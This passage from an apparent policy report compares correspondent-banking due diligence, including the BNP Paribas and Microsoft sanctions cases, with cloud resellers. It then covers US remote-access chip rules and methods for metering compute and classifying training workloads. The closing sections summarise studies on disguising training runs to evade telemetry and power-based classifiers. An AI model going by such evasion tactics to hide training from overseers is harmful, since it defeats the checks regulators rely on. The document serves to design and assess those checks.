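Banks collect information about each other through a standard form with over 100 questions, the Wolfsberg Group's *Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire (CBDDQ) V1.4* (2023). The respondent bank has to state whether it lets other banks use its accounts, whether it can identify those banks, and whether it has controls against "stripping", which means removing details from a payment message to get past sanctions filters. According to the Wolfsberg Group's *CBDDQ/FCCQ FAQs V3.0*, two senior managers must sign the form, one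 from the business side and one from compliance, and the bank should update it every 12 to 18 months. The signatures make a false answer riskier, but the answers are still self-reported.

### How BNP Paribas hid its customers

In July 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to break US sanctions. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, the bank admitted moving at least $8.8 billion through the American financial system for parties in Sudan, Iran and Cuba between 2004 and 2012. Its Geneva subsidiary handled most of the Sudanese business, and by 2006 it managed letters of credit (a bank's promise to pay for goods) for about a quarter of Sudan's exports. More than 90 percent of these letters were in dollars, so the payments normally had to pass through American banks.

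The simplest way to hide a customer was to leave its name out of the payment message. Sudanese banks asked BNP Paribas's Geneva office to pay "without mentioning our name", and staff complied. Until 2004, written policy barred employees from listing Sudanese names in messages to American banks. Staff sometimes replaced the customer's name with the bank's own or a code word, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* with BNP Paribas. Some offices also tended to use cover payments for sanctioned customers and serial payments, which revealed more about the parties, for others.

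Even the best fuzzy matching could not have caught these payments, because the messages the American banks screened contained no Sudanese names.

The Geneva subsidiary also used banks outside Sudan and the United States, which its staff called "satellite banks". Nine of them had opened accounts there by 2005. A Sudanese bank would first transfer dollars to a satellite bank's account in Geneva. This transfer took place within BNP Paribas, so no American bank could see it. The satellite bank then sent the money on through an American bank, which saw a real bank correctly named as the sender. The satellite bank often waited a day or two before sending the money so that nobody would connect the two transfers.

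In February 2006 American banks blocked three payments linked to a Cuban loan because BNP Paribas staff had forgotten to remove the Cuban names. BNP Paribas deleted the names, combined the three payments into one and sent it through an unrelated American bank, which had blocked one of the original three. BNP Paribas then sent another 188 payments for the same loan, worth about $37 million, through that bank without mentioning Cuba. It had used the same bank for most of its Sudanese payments since 2004, partly to protect its own New York branch from penalties. A law firm had suggested, wrongly, that US authorities might be unable to punish BNP Paribas if an unrelated bank made the payments.

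A correspondent bank can question a payment, but it relies on the respondent bank for an honest answer. In January 2012 an American bank stopped a $500,000 payment from a Dubai company and asked BNP Paribas whether Iran was involved. BNP Paribas asked the company, which denied any connection in an email sent from an address belonging to an Iranian energy group. A BNP Paribas compliance officer approved the denial without looking at the customer's file, which had "Iranian ownership" written on it by hand. OFAC found that over the next ten months BNP Paribas made 64 more payments for the company through the United States, worth more than $292 million.

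Senior managers knew about the compliance staff's concerns. In August 2005 a compliance officer in Geneva warned that the use of satellite banks "effectively means that we are circumventing the US embargo". Compliance staff took their concerns to senior executives the next month, but one executive dismissed the concerns and asked that nobody take minutes.

BNP Paribas's penalties came to $8.97 billion, including a forfeiture of $8.83 billion and a fine of $140 million. The total included payments to several regulators, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*. Thirteen employees had to leave, including the group's chief operating officer, and the court put the bank on probation for five years. New York's financial regulator also suspended the bank's direct dollar clearing in the business lines most involved for a year from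 January 2015, a milder form of the restriction the bank had helped Sudan avoid.

### The chain between a data centre and a developer

Suppose a property company owns a data centre in Texas and leases it to a cloud firm, which installs 20,000 AI chips. The cloud firm sells access to the chips to a reseller, which rents them to a developer for a training run.

| Party | Equivalent in banking | What it normally sees | What it can cut off |
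|---|---|---|---|
| Property company | None | Its tenant and the electricity used | Power to the building |
| Cloud firm | Correspondent | The reseller's account and how hard the chips are working | Any of the chips |
| Reseller | Respondent | The developer's identity and payments | The developer's account |
| Developer | Respondent's customer | The code, the purpose and the licence | Its own run |

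If the reseller sells to another reseller, the developer is like a customer of the Ugandan bank. The cloud firm may know only that a company it has never investigated is using a lot of computing power through a reseller it has investigated.

When a cloud firm's computing power is resold, the firm loses some of the control that renting gives it, because it no longer knows who the users are unless the reseller passes on their names. In a 2023 comment to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan noted that President Biden's executive order of that year, since revoked, called for rules requiring foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify their customers.

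A cloud firm does have more time than the New York bank, which has to decide about the timber payment before it moves the money. The cloud firm can ask questions throughout a 145-day run. But a payment message has a place for the customer's name, while a computing job usually comes with no statement of whose work it is. A licensing law would have to require that information, for instance by making the reseller submit the developer's name and licence number with any large order.

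Leaving that information blank worked for BNP Paribas, but it would not work for a reseller, because a missing licence number is a reason to refuse a large training run. A dishonest reseller would need a disguise more like the satellite banks, such as presenting one developer's run as the ordinary work of many small customers or attaching another developer's licence. The cloud firm would have a better chance of noticing than the American banks did, because it could compare the reseller's account with how the chips were being used.

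### Microsoft's missing customers

Microsoft had this problem with software, and in April 2023 it settled with OFAC and the Commerce Department over sales to sanctioned customers. OFAC (2023) counted 1,339 apparent violations between July 2012 and April 2019, involving about $12.1 million of software and services. Most involved listed Russian companies or customers in Crimea.

Microsoft's Russian subsidiary found customers and helped negotiate bulk deals, but a Russian reseller signed the contract and collected the money. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary billed the reseller once a year. In some of these sales programmes, Microsoft did not get complete or accurate information about the final customers from its resellers or any other source. Yet those customers went on using Microsoft's servers to download, activate and update their software.

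Better information from resellers would have solved only part of the problem. Even when Microsoft knew the customer's name, address and tax number, its screening did not combine these details across its databases. It missed companies owned by listed parties, and names written in Cyrillic or Chinese script. It was also slow to recheck existing customers after the SDN list changed.

Some Microsoft employees also hid customers. After OFAC listed the Russian construction company Stroygazmontazh in 2014, Microsoft's screening rejected one of the company's subsidiaries. Employees in Russia then placed orders for the subsidiary under a false name. The Commerce Department's part of the case covered seven occasions in 2016 and 2017, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *International Trade Enforcement Roundup* (2023). Mondaq's *BIS And OFAC Reach Sanctions Settlement With Microsoft* reports that staff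 discussed getting software to two companies on the Entity List, one of them a shipbuilder, by selling it to unlisted affiliates.

Microsoft paid OFAC $2.98 million. The Commerce Department set its own penalty at $624,013 but credited $276,382 because of the OFAC settlement, so the total was about $3.3 million. The amount was small partly because Microsoft had found and reported the violations itself. It also cut off the listed customers, disabled their software keys, reduced the number of its Russian resellers and began screening customers continuously instead of only at each sale.

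OFAC concluded that companies selling through resellers need enough information about any end user with whom they have an ongoing relationship. This applies even more strongly to computing power, because a training run stops as soon as the cloud firm switches off the chips, whereas a customer can run installed Microsoft software for months with little help from the company.

### Which bank tools would work on resellers

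A cloud firm could adapt the Wolfsberg questionnaire fairly easily. The firm would ask each reseller whether it sells to other resellers, how it verifies its customers, and whether it can tell which customer is using which chips. The answers would expose careless resellers, and a false answer would give the firm grounds to end the contract. But the questionnaire would do little against a reseller willing to lie, as BNP Paribas was when it dealt with American banks.

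A cloud firm could also apply the shell-bank test to resellers, refusing to sell large amounts of computing power to any that lack a real office, staff and customer records. The test's remaining requirement, a regulator that can inspect the business, would be harder to meet because few countries supervise cloud resellers as they do banks. The law would have to give some authority the job of inspecting them.

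End-customer disclosure would be more useful than either. The reseller could be required to name every customer likely to use more than 10^25 FLOP in a year, a tenth of the licence threshold. That would take about 800 of the chips in the example running all year, so most customers could stay anonymous. A reseller that ran all 20,000 chips for a year without naming anyone would have to claim at least 26 separate customers, and the cloud firm could reasonably ask to see their contracts.

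Resellers will object that the cloud firm competes with them and could use the customer list to poach their best customers. The reseller could instead give the names to the regulator, which would tell the cloud firm only whether a valid licence covered the job. A developer might also buy from several resellers that use different cloud firms. For customers who spread work over several providers, Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the names their lists share without revealing the rest. This would work for resold computing only if the lists included the resellers' customers too.

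When the American bank asked BNP Paribas about the Dubai company, it had no audit rights and could not open the customer's file. US rules do not require correspondent banks to have a written contract with their respondents, but many of the terms such a contract might contain, such as limits on third-party use, would suit computing. A cloud firm's contract with a reseller should let an independent auditor compare the reseller's customer records with its bills and the usage logs. Microsoft's experience suggests that the auditor should also examine the cloud firm's own sales staff, who may earn more by not asking questions.

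Cutting off a weak reseller is the strongest tool but also the least precise, because the same account might serve a hospital and a hundred small businesses as well as one unlicensed developer. The cloud firm could first stop the suspicious job and refuse new large orders, then close the account after giving the other customers time to move. It would need the same protection from lawsuits that American banks have when they close a correspondent account over a missing certificate. Otherwise, its lawyers might advise it to keep serving a reseller it no longer trusted.

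### Who should be responsible

Heim and colleagues focused on the companies that own and operate data centres, but in a long chain the owner and the operator can be different companies. The main duty should probably fall on whoever controls the chips, which in the Texas example is the cloud firm. It can measure how much computing the reseller uses and stop the job, and a regulator would have far fewer cloud firms than resellers to supervise. A landlord that provides only the building and electricity knows too little to check a licence, but it could still be required to identify its tenant and cut the power on an official order.

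The reseller would have to verify the developer, pass on the licence number and answer for any false statement. It should also impose the same terms on any reseller below it. For runs above the threshold, the law could allow only one reseller between the cloud firm and the developer. Correspondent banking has no such limit. But small banks sometimes cannot make payments without nesting, whereas a developer that can afford a $139 million training run can find a more direct supplier.

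Lawmakers would also have to decide how far to hold the cloud firm responsible for a reseller's lies. Making it liable for every unlicensed run, regardless of what it knew, would give it a strong reason to investigate. But it might also stop dealing with small resellers, much as some banks have withdrawn from risky countries. A fairer rule would make the cloud firm strictly liable for failing to ask for a licence when a reseller orders enough chips for a run above the threshold. It would be liable for false information about the developer's identity only if it had reason to know the information was false. Under that rule, a cloud firm could not rely on a denial like the Dubai company's if its own usage data showed thousands of chips working on a single model.

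## What US rules already ask compute providers and data centres to check

No American law yet makes a cloud firm ask for a training licence, but export law already requires many data centres abroad to find out whose work their chips are doing. The main source of this duty is the Commerce Department's interim final rule on remote access to chips, which BIS put into force on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule takes effect first and the public comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.)

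Until then, export law mostly did not restrict renting computing capacity. BIS advised in 2009 that its rules did not cover capacity supplied over a network, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule restricts renting indirectly, by controlling the supply of chips to the data centre.

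### Who needs a licence under the November rule

Suppose an American chip maker sells 20,000 chips to a data centre in Japan, which plans to rent them to a Chinese AI developer. If the chip maker knows of the plan, it needs a BIS licence before shipping. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a company that deliberately avoids the facts can count as knowing them.

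If the data centre instead buys the chips for Japanese customers and takes on the Chinese developer a year later, the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, has to get the licence. Morrison Foerster note that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale. The requirement also covers chips inside a foreign-made server, however small the American share of the server's value.

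The rule covers customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). BIS decides licence applications case by case. Data centres that supplied these customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

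BIS also commented in the rule on the legal status of earlier deals in which Chinese companies used chips remotely. Morrison Foerster consider those comments open to challenge.

### How much computing is "significant"

A data centre needs a licence only if it supplies these customers with a "significant" amount of computing power, which means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, multiply its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. The chip in the earlier examples can do 10^15 operations a second. If those are 16-bit operations:

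- TPP of one chip: 1,000 × 16 = 16,000
- Chips needed to reach the threshold: 12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750

At $2 an hour per chip, a customer renting 750 chips would pay $36,000 a day. At 40 percent of their top speed, the chips would carry out about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, so they would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. The threshold is therefore far below the one in most training licence proposals.

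It is also easier to apply. The data centre has to count the chips it makes available, but not measure how heavily they are used or decide where one training run ends and the next begins. Splitting a run to stay within the limit is also harder. A developer who wanted 20,000 chips without exceeding 750 in any one place would need 27 data centres, and linked data centres count as one.

The drawback of a threshold based on capacity is that it covers a lot of work unrelated to training a frontier model. BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, so the threshold covers a company that uses 1,000 chips to answer customers' questions. It also leaves out a company that trains a model on 700 chips, even if the training runs for several years.

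### Ownership checks and the exemption for recommender systems

BIS requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to check for any stake or control held by persons in the arms-embargo countries or Macau. This check is broader than the licence test, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If a Chinese fund owns 30 percent of a Singaporean start-up, the data centre should find out about the stake, but the start-up may still not count as Chinese. The data centre would then have to ask whether the fund controls the company, without a numerical threshold like the one banks have under the 50 Percent Rule.

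For one kind of customer, the data centre also needs to know what the chips are for. The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. A data centre in Japan would therefore need a licence if a Chinese retailer rented 5,000 chips to train a chatbot, but not if the retailer used them to recommend products.

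The retailer knows which of these it is doing, but the data centre must mostly rely on what the retailer says. Heavy use of advanced chips proves little, because companies also train recommender systems on them. The retailer could also switch to a different job overnight. A cautious operator would ask for a signed declaration and a right to audit it, and could not safely ignore signs that the declaration was false.

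The recommender exemption is a useful early test of whether data centres can tell permitted work from restricted work. Some customers will probably try to abuse the exemption because the stakes are high. A compute provider would face much the same problem under a training licence law that exempted inference.

### Five more countries and the consequences of a breach

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this part if the exporter or other supplier meets reporting requirements. A Malaysian cloud firm would therefore need a licence for its chips, while an American competitor in Malaysia would not.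 The American firm would still need a licence to rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese AI developer.

A data centre that keeps serving Chinese customers without a licence after the 90 days may "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a company that plans to expand, but less so to one that already has all the chips it wants. BIS may also put foreign companies that evade the rule on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the American export system.

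According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added seven Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List on 23 November, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

Suppliers and lenders reacted quickly as well. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Some data centres with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. Some of these companies may be refusing business that BIS would have licensed.

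At the end of November Nvidia also began requiring cloud providers outside the US that rent out its data centre chips to prove where the chips are, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports. These checks should help against smuggling, but the wrong customer can still use a correctly located chip over the internet. Smuggling is still a large gap. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power use of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, where an American rule for data centres is hard to enforce.

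### Conditions on chips sold to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows case-by-case review of applications to export certain chips to China, which the Bureau had normally refused. It covers chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, defined as those with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below a set limit. To qualify, the exporter must meet a long list of conditions, several of which concern the buyer's own customers.

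A Chinese cloud company that wants to buy H200 chips and rent them out must have KYC procedures that keep forbidden parties from using the chips remotely. These parties include military and military-intelligence users and companies on the Entity List. The exporter must send BIS a description of the procedures and a list of the intended cloud customers that are located, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent, in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries.

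The cloud company and its customers may not pass on the weights of a model trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission, or give a forbidden party remote access to the model. The US has dropped its general export control on model weights, but the restriction on passing them on still applies to a narrow group of chips.

As written, this comes close to the end-customer disclosure a cloud firm would want from a reseller, but verification is weak. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm how fast the chips are, but no independent body has to test whether the buyer's KYC works. BIS says it will routinely confirm parts of what exporters certify, but doing so inside a Chinese data centre would be difficult without the Chinese government's help. The exporter depends on the buyer for information, as Microsoft depended on its Russian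 resellers.

The conditions also amount to a blacklist with some extra paperwork. Once BIS has approved the export, a Chinese developer that is not on a blacklist and has no military connection can train any model on the chips, as long as the exporter has disclosed the developer as a customer.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule has a large gap because renting out chips inside the United States doesn't export them. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the US and use them from abroad. A Chinese developer could therefore need to use a licensed data centre in Japan but not in Texas.

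The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access to restricted items, as it controls exports, even when no chips are shipped or transferred. The bill would not itself ban renting out chips or set a compute threshold, so a cloud firm's duties would depend on the rules Commerce wrote afterwards.

The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Patel, Doug and colleagues expected it or something similar to move forward in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026), and on 4 December Nanos and colleagues still described it as coming. The Senate does not appear to have passed it. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. An earlier version expired after the House passed it in September 2024.

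The bill passed the House by a wide margin, but it is unclear how the administration would use the power. Rhodium Group considers two scenarios. In one, President Trump makes a deal that sends Chinese demand through the largest American cloud companies. Those companies would become the main gatekeepers for Chinese developers, and the government could set terms for each customer. In the other, the US enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and stops licensing H200 exports to China. The US would then have 12 times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese firms can use, instead of 6 times.

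That estimate combines three policies, so it doesn't show how much the control on renting would achieve alone. By 2030 the ratio in the strict scenario could be from 5 to 17, depending mainly on how many chips China makes for itself. Chinese developers with enough domestic chips would have little reason to use a data centre that American regulators oversee.

### The 2024 plan to identify cloud customers

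In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have applied directly to American cloud companies. The rule was based on President Trump's January 2021 order against foreign hackers who rent American servers under false names, and on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which added concerns about AI training.

The proposal would have required cloud providers to establish whether each customer was foreign, verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and keep records such as their addresses, payment details and IP addresses. Their foreign resellers would have had to do the same. Providers would also have had 15 days to report any foreign customer's training run for a large model that could help with cyberattacks. They could have served the customer in the meantime without waiting for permission, but Commerce could have ordered them to restrict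 or refuse accounts for particular foreign persons or countries.

Biden's order provisionally defined a large model for these reports as one that required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster in one data centre capable of 10^20 operations a second. The developer with 20,000 chips would not have qualified even after 145 days, because its cluster had only a fifth of the required speed. A drafter of a training licence could avoid this loophole by using only the total number of operations.

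Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule, and the revocation removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order still provided a basis for identifying customers, but Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule on that either.

Cloud companies had objected to the cost, because finding the foreign customers would have meant checking every customer, including a student renting one small server for an afternoon. A rule against hackers could hardly exempt small customers, since hackers need little computing power. This problem matters much less for AI training. If providers verified only customers with at least 750 of the example chips, each customer would be spending about $13 million a year, and the cost of checking its registration papers and owners would be trivial in comparison.

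The privacy objection was that providers would collect identity documents and IP addresses from people who weren't suspected of anything, and that thieves could steal these records or officials could misuse them. A high threshold helps here too, because hardly any private individuals rent 750 chips. Companies would still worry about revealing their plans, since a list of who is training on how many chips is commercially valuable. Recording only high-level usage data, as Heim and colleagues proposed, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

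The objection that checks lose US providers business is harder to dismiss. A foreign customer who dislikes the paperwork can move to a provider outside the US, unless other countries adopt the same standards, as Egan and Heim wanted. The November rule depends less on other governments, because it also applies to data centres abroad that use American-controlled chips. A Chinese company gains little by leaving an American cloud firm for a Thai one if both use the same chips. But the rule also gives the company a stronger reason to switch to Chinese chips. Rhodium Group describes this as a central argument of opponents of tighter controls, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

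### How close these rules come to a licence check

The table compares the November rule with a training licence for runs above 10^26 FLOP, assuming a law required the licence in both places. The customers are invented.

| Customer and job | Where the chips are | Licence under the November rule? | Training licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer, 145-day training run on 20,000 chips | Japan | Yes | Yes |
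| The same developer and run | Texas | No | Yes |
| British developer, the same run | Japan | No | Yes |
| Chinese hospital group using a finished model on 1,000 chips | Japan | Yes | No |
| Chinese retailer's recommender system on 5,000 chips | Japan | No, exempt | No |

The two systems give different results for the three customers in the middle. The British and Chinese developers may be training equally dangerous models, but the November rule treats them differently because of where their headquarters are. BIS is concerned that a foreign rival could use advanced AI for weapons, spying or cyberattacks. BIS does not ask whether a model might be dangerous in its developer's hands, or whether the developer has done any safety testing.

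Under the November rule, the supplier of the chips or the data centre applies for permission to serve a group of customers, whereas a developer would hold a training licence for its own run. A data centre in Japan therefore has no register where it can look up the Chinese developer, and no licence number to ask for.

A data centre that complies properly with the November rule will have built much of what a licence check needs. It will know who ultimately owns its large customers, how many chips each one can use and, where the exemption matters, what the chips are for. It will also need a way to turn down a profitable customer. To check training licences, it would also have to record the total operations used in each training run and set up a link to the licensing authority.

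BIS might be able to attach safety tests to its own licences, since it reviews applications case by case and already sets conditions on model weights for some chips. Those tests would apply only to customers from the arms-embargo countries and Macau. Congress would probably need to pass a separate law to cover the British developer in Japan or an American one in Texas.

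## Measuring compute and recognising a training run

A bank can see the payer, payee and amount of a payment, but a compute provider's bill shows who rented the chips and for how many chip-hours, not what they did with them. The November rule mostly avoids this problem by counting chips. To apply a licence threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a provider also has to estimate how many operations a customer has used and work out whether they were used to train a model.

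### Counting the operations

Heim and colleagues call the estimate compute accounting. In its simplest form it needs only one formula:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a job achieves. It is usually well below 100 percent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days on Nvidia H100 chips at 34 percent utilisation. The H100's top speed with 16-bit numbers is 989 teraFLOP (989 × 10^12 FLOP) per second.

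- Seconds in 90 days: 90 × 86,400 = 7,776,000
- FLOP per chip: 989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21
- Chips needed: 10^26 / (2.6 × 10^21) ≈ 38,000

Heim and colleagues estimate that the same total, utilisation and time would require around 60,000 H100s. They do not state the top speed they assumed, but it would have to be about 630 teraFLOP per second per chip. A slower version of the H100, rated at 756 teraFLOP per second, would need only about 50,000 chips. If the top speed were 989 teraFLOP per second, a cluster of 60,000 would finish in 57 days. Two providers that assumed different top speeds for the same chips could therefore disagree by a month about when a customer crosses the threshold, so the regulator would need to publish a top speed for each chip.

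The top speed also depends on how many bits each number uses. Developers can do much of the training with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, which recent chips process much faster. The table repeats the calculation for Nvidia's newer Rubin chip, using the specifications in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*.

| Chip and number size | Top speed (FLOP per second) | Chips needed for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
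|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 0.989 × 10^15 | 38,000 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 9,500 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17.5 × 10^15 | 2,200 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35 × 10^15 | 1,100 |

These figures assume 34 percent utilisation throughout, which is probably too high for the lower-precision formats. A provider that assumed 16-bit numbers while its customer was using 8-bit ones could still record less than a quarter of the true total. If it always assumed 4-bit numbers to be safe, it could overestimate the compute used by a 16-bit job almost ninefold and ask for unnecessary licences.

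The provider already has the number of chips and the hours from its billing records, which customers can hardly falsify. Utilisation is harder to measure. Heim and colleagues suggest reading the counters inside the chips, or measuring how much data moves in and out of their memory. Power use also gives a rough estimate, though it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. If the provider has none of these readings, it can assume the chips ran at full speed and calculate an upper limit on the compute used. For the developer with 20,000 chips in the earlier examples, that upper limit would reach 10^26 FLOP after 58 days, while the actual total would take 145 days to reach it.

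Developers can also estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of training data. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) gives a figure of about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (one of the model's weights) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would need about 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission accepts either this kind of calculation or one based on the hardware, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

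A compute provider can't see how many parameters a model has or how many tokens it is trained on, but a licence application could state both. If those figures implied 10^26 FLOP and the provider had counted 3 × 10^26, the provider would have good reason to ask why. Small differences would mean little. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the Commission, notes that training compute is hard to estimate for complex models and that the methods need standardising.

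### What the provider can see

A provider can know how much compute a customer has used without knowing what it was for. Workload classification means deciding whether a job is training, inference or something unrelated to AI. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often already collect the relevant data to keep their machines running well.

| Data | What it can show | Does the provider have it? |
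|---|---|---|
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes |
| Network | Which machines are working together, and how much data enters and leaves | Yes |
| Power | How hard the machines are working, and how steadily | Yes |
| Readings from inside the chips | Use of the processing cores and memory | Some providers |
| Code and training data | What the job actually is | No, by design |

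A large training run typically keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks. The chips exchange data with one another in regular patterns but send little to the internet. A chatbot service continually receives questions and sends answers over the internet, and its load tends to rise and fall with its users' daily routines.

To use these differences, Heim and colleagues propose that each provider first list the few hardware set-ups it offers that could train a frontier model. It would run known jobs on them, record what each looks like, and ask customers to declare what they are running. Software would then compare the declarations with the data, and staff would follow up doubtful cases.

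A customer might one day be able to prove that its declaration is true. Some modern chips have a protected area that can confirm what code ran there without revealing the code to the provider. The customer could use this to show that its chips were only answering questions. Heim and colleagues caution that, when they wrote, nobody had fully tested such methods in ordinary commercial use.

### What the 95 percent figure measures

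Heim and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95 percent for classifiers based on data from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster. That figure measures how well the classifiers identified the kind of neural network being trained, not how well they distinguished training from other work. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) made the labelled data by running 3,430 AI training jobs themselves. The challenge was to tell which of 26 kinds of neural network each job was training. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, then raised the best accuracy from 90 percent to just over 95.

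Those classifiers could tell an image model from a language model, but they had no examples of inference to distinguish from training. Unlike a frontier data centre, the cluster had only two chips in each machine. Tang and colleagues found that one method was right 93 percent of the time when it used a minute from the middle of a job, but only 82 percent when it used the first minute. They suggest that many jobs look alike at the start because they are all loading data.

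Heim and colleagues doubted that the accuracy would carry over to commercial use, because researchers who run the jobs themselves tend to use standard software and data, while those of real customers vary much more. They also thought a 5 percent error rate could be too high if a false alarm meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, 10 of which need a licence, and its classifier is wrong 5 percent of the time in both directions:

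- False alarms: 990 × 0.05 ≈ 50
- Jobs correctly flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

About one alert in six would be real, compared with one in 500 in the bank example. Sixty alerts are also few enough for someone to ring the customer about each one. The missed job is more worrying, because the provider would miss one unlicensed run in 20 on average, and even one may matter.

### Better results from 2026

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) reports a more relevant test. The researchers ran 162 different jobs, including training, inference, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining, on nine types of Nvidia chip. Once a second, they recorded nine basic readings that the chips produce anyway, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier did not use the customer's code or data.

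It separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. It recognised 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. At those rates, the 1,000 jobs above would produce about 10 correct alerts and 30 false alarms, so about one alert in four would be correct.

Two things complicate that calculation. The classifier detects training of any size, so if 400 of the 1,000 jobs were ordinary small training runs, it would flag nearly all 400, and the provider would need compute accounting to set them aside. The published rates also apply to half-minute stretches of work. A day-long job has 2,880 of these, so at a 3 percent error rate almost any such job would trigger at least one false alarm. The provider would have to look at the share of stretches flagged over hours or days, which should remove random errors but not those from a job that looks like training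 the whole time.

Training is recognisable partly because it needs roughly three times as much computation per token as inference. During inference, the model processes the text once to answer a question. To learn from the text, it must also work backwards through its calculations to find how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the first pass.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their own classifier with 20 families of disguise. Its accuracy averaged 92 percent on disguises it had not been trained on. In the hardest cases, where the person hiding the training had studied how the classifier worked, it detected between 43 and 87 percent of the disguised training jobs. After retraining on examples of those disguises, it detected all of them. Jobs spread over several chips were harder to hide than jobs on one chip. This is encouraging because a frontier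 run needs thousands of chips, but the largest tests used only eight.

The readings are useful only if they are genuine. A customer who rents chips normally has no control over the machine's underlying software, so the provider can trust the readings. A company that trains models in its own data centre has that control and could send false readings to a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that this case requires tamper-resistant hardware, which would have to sign the readings so that nobody could replace them.

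An inspector could instead measure the electricity from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models absent from its training data. The signal was especially distinctive when the chip updated the model's weights.

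They then tested four ways to disguise training. For each one, they used a classifier trained only on the other three. It caught the training at least 99 percent of the time for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it caught between 48 and 88 percent, or at least 98 percent once they added a rule to detect the weight update. The fourth disguise changed only a small part of the model, so it would be of limited use to someone training a new model from scratch.

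Disguising a training run also slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. With the same slowdown, the $139 million run in the earlier example would cost about $190 million to $450 million. This is a rough estimate, because Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip and models far smaller than those at the frontier. Their method also needs a probe inside the data centre, and probably an inspector who stays there.

Together, the two studies make workload classification look much more practical than it did in 2024, but neither tested a cluster of tens of thousands of chips. Providers would also have to keep retraining their classifiers as chips and training methods change.

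### Splitting one run into several

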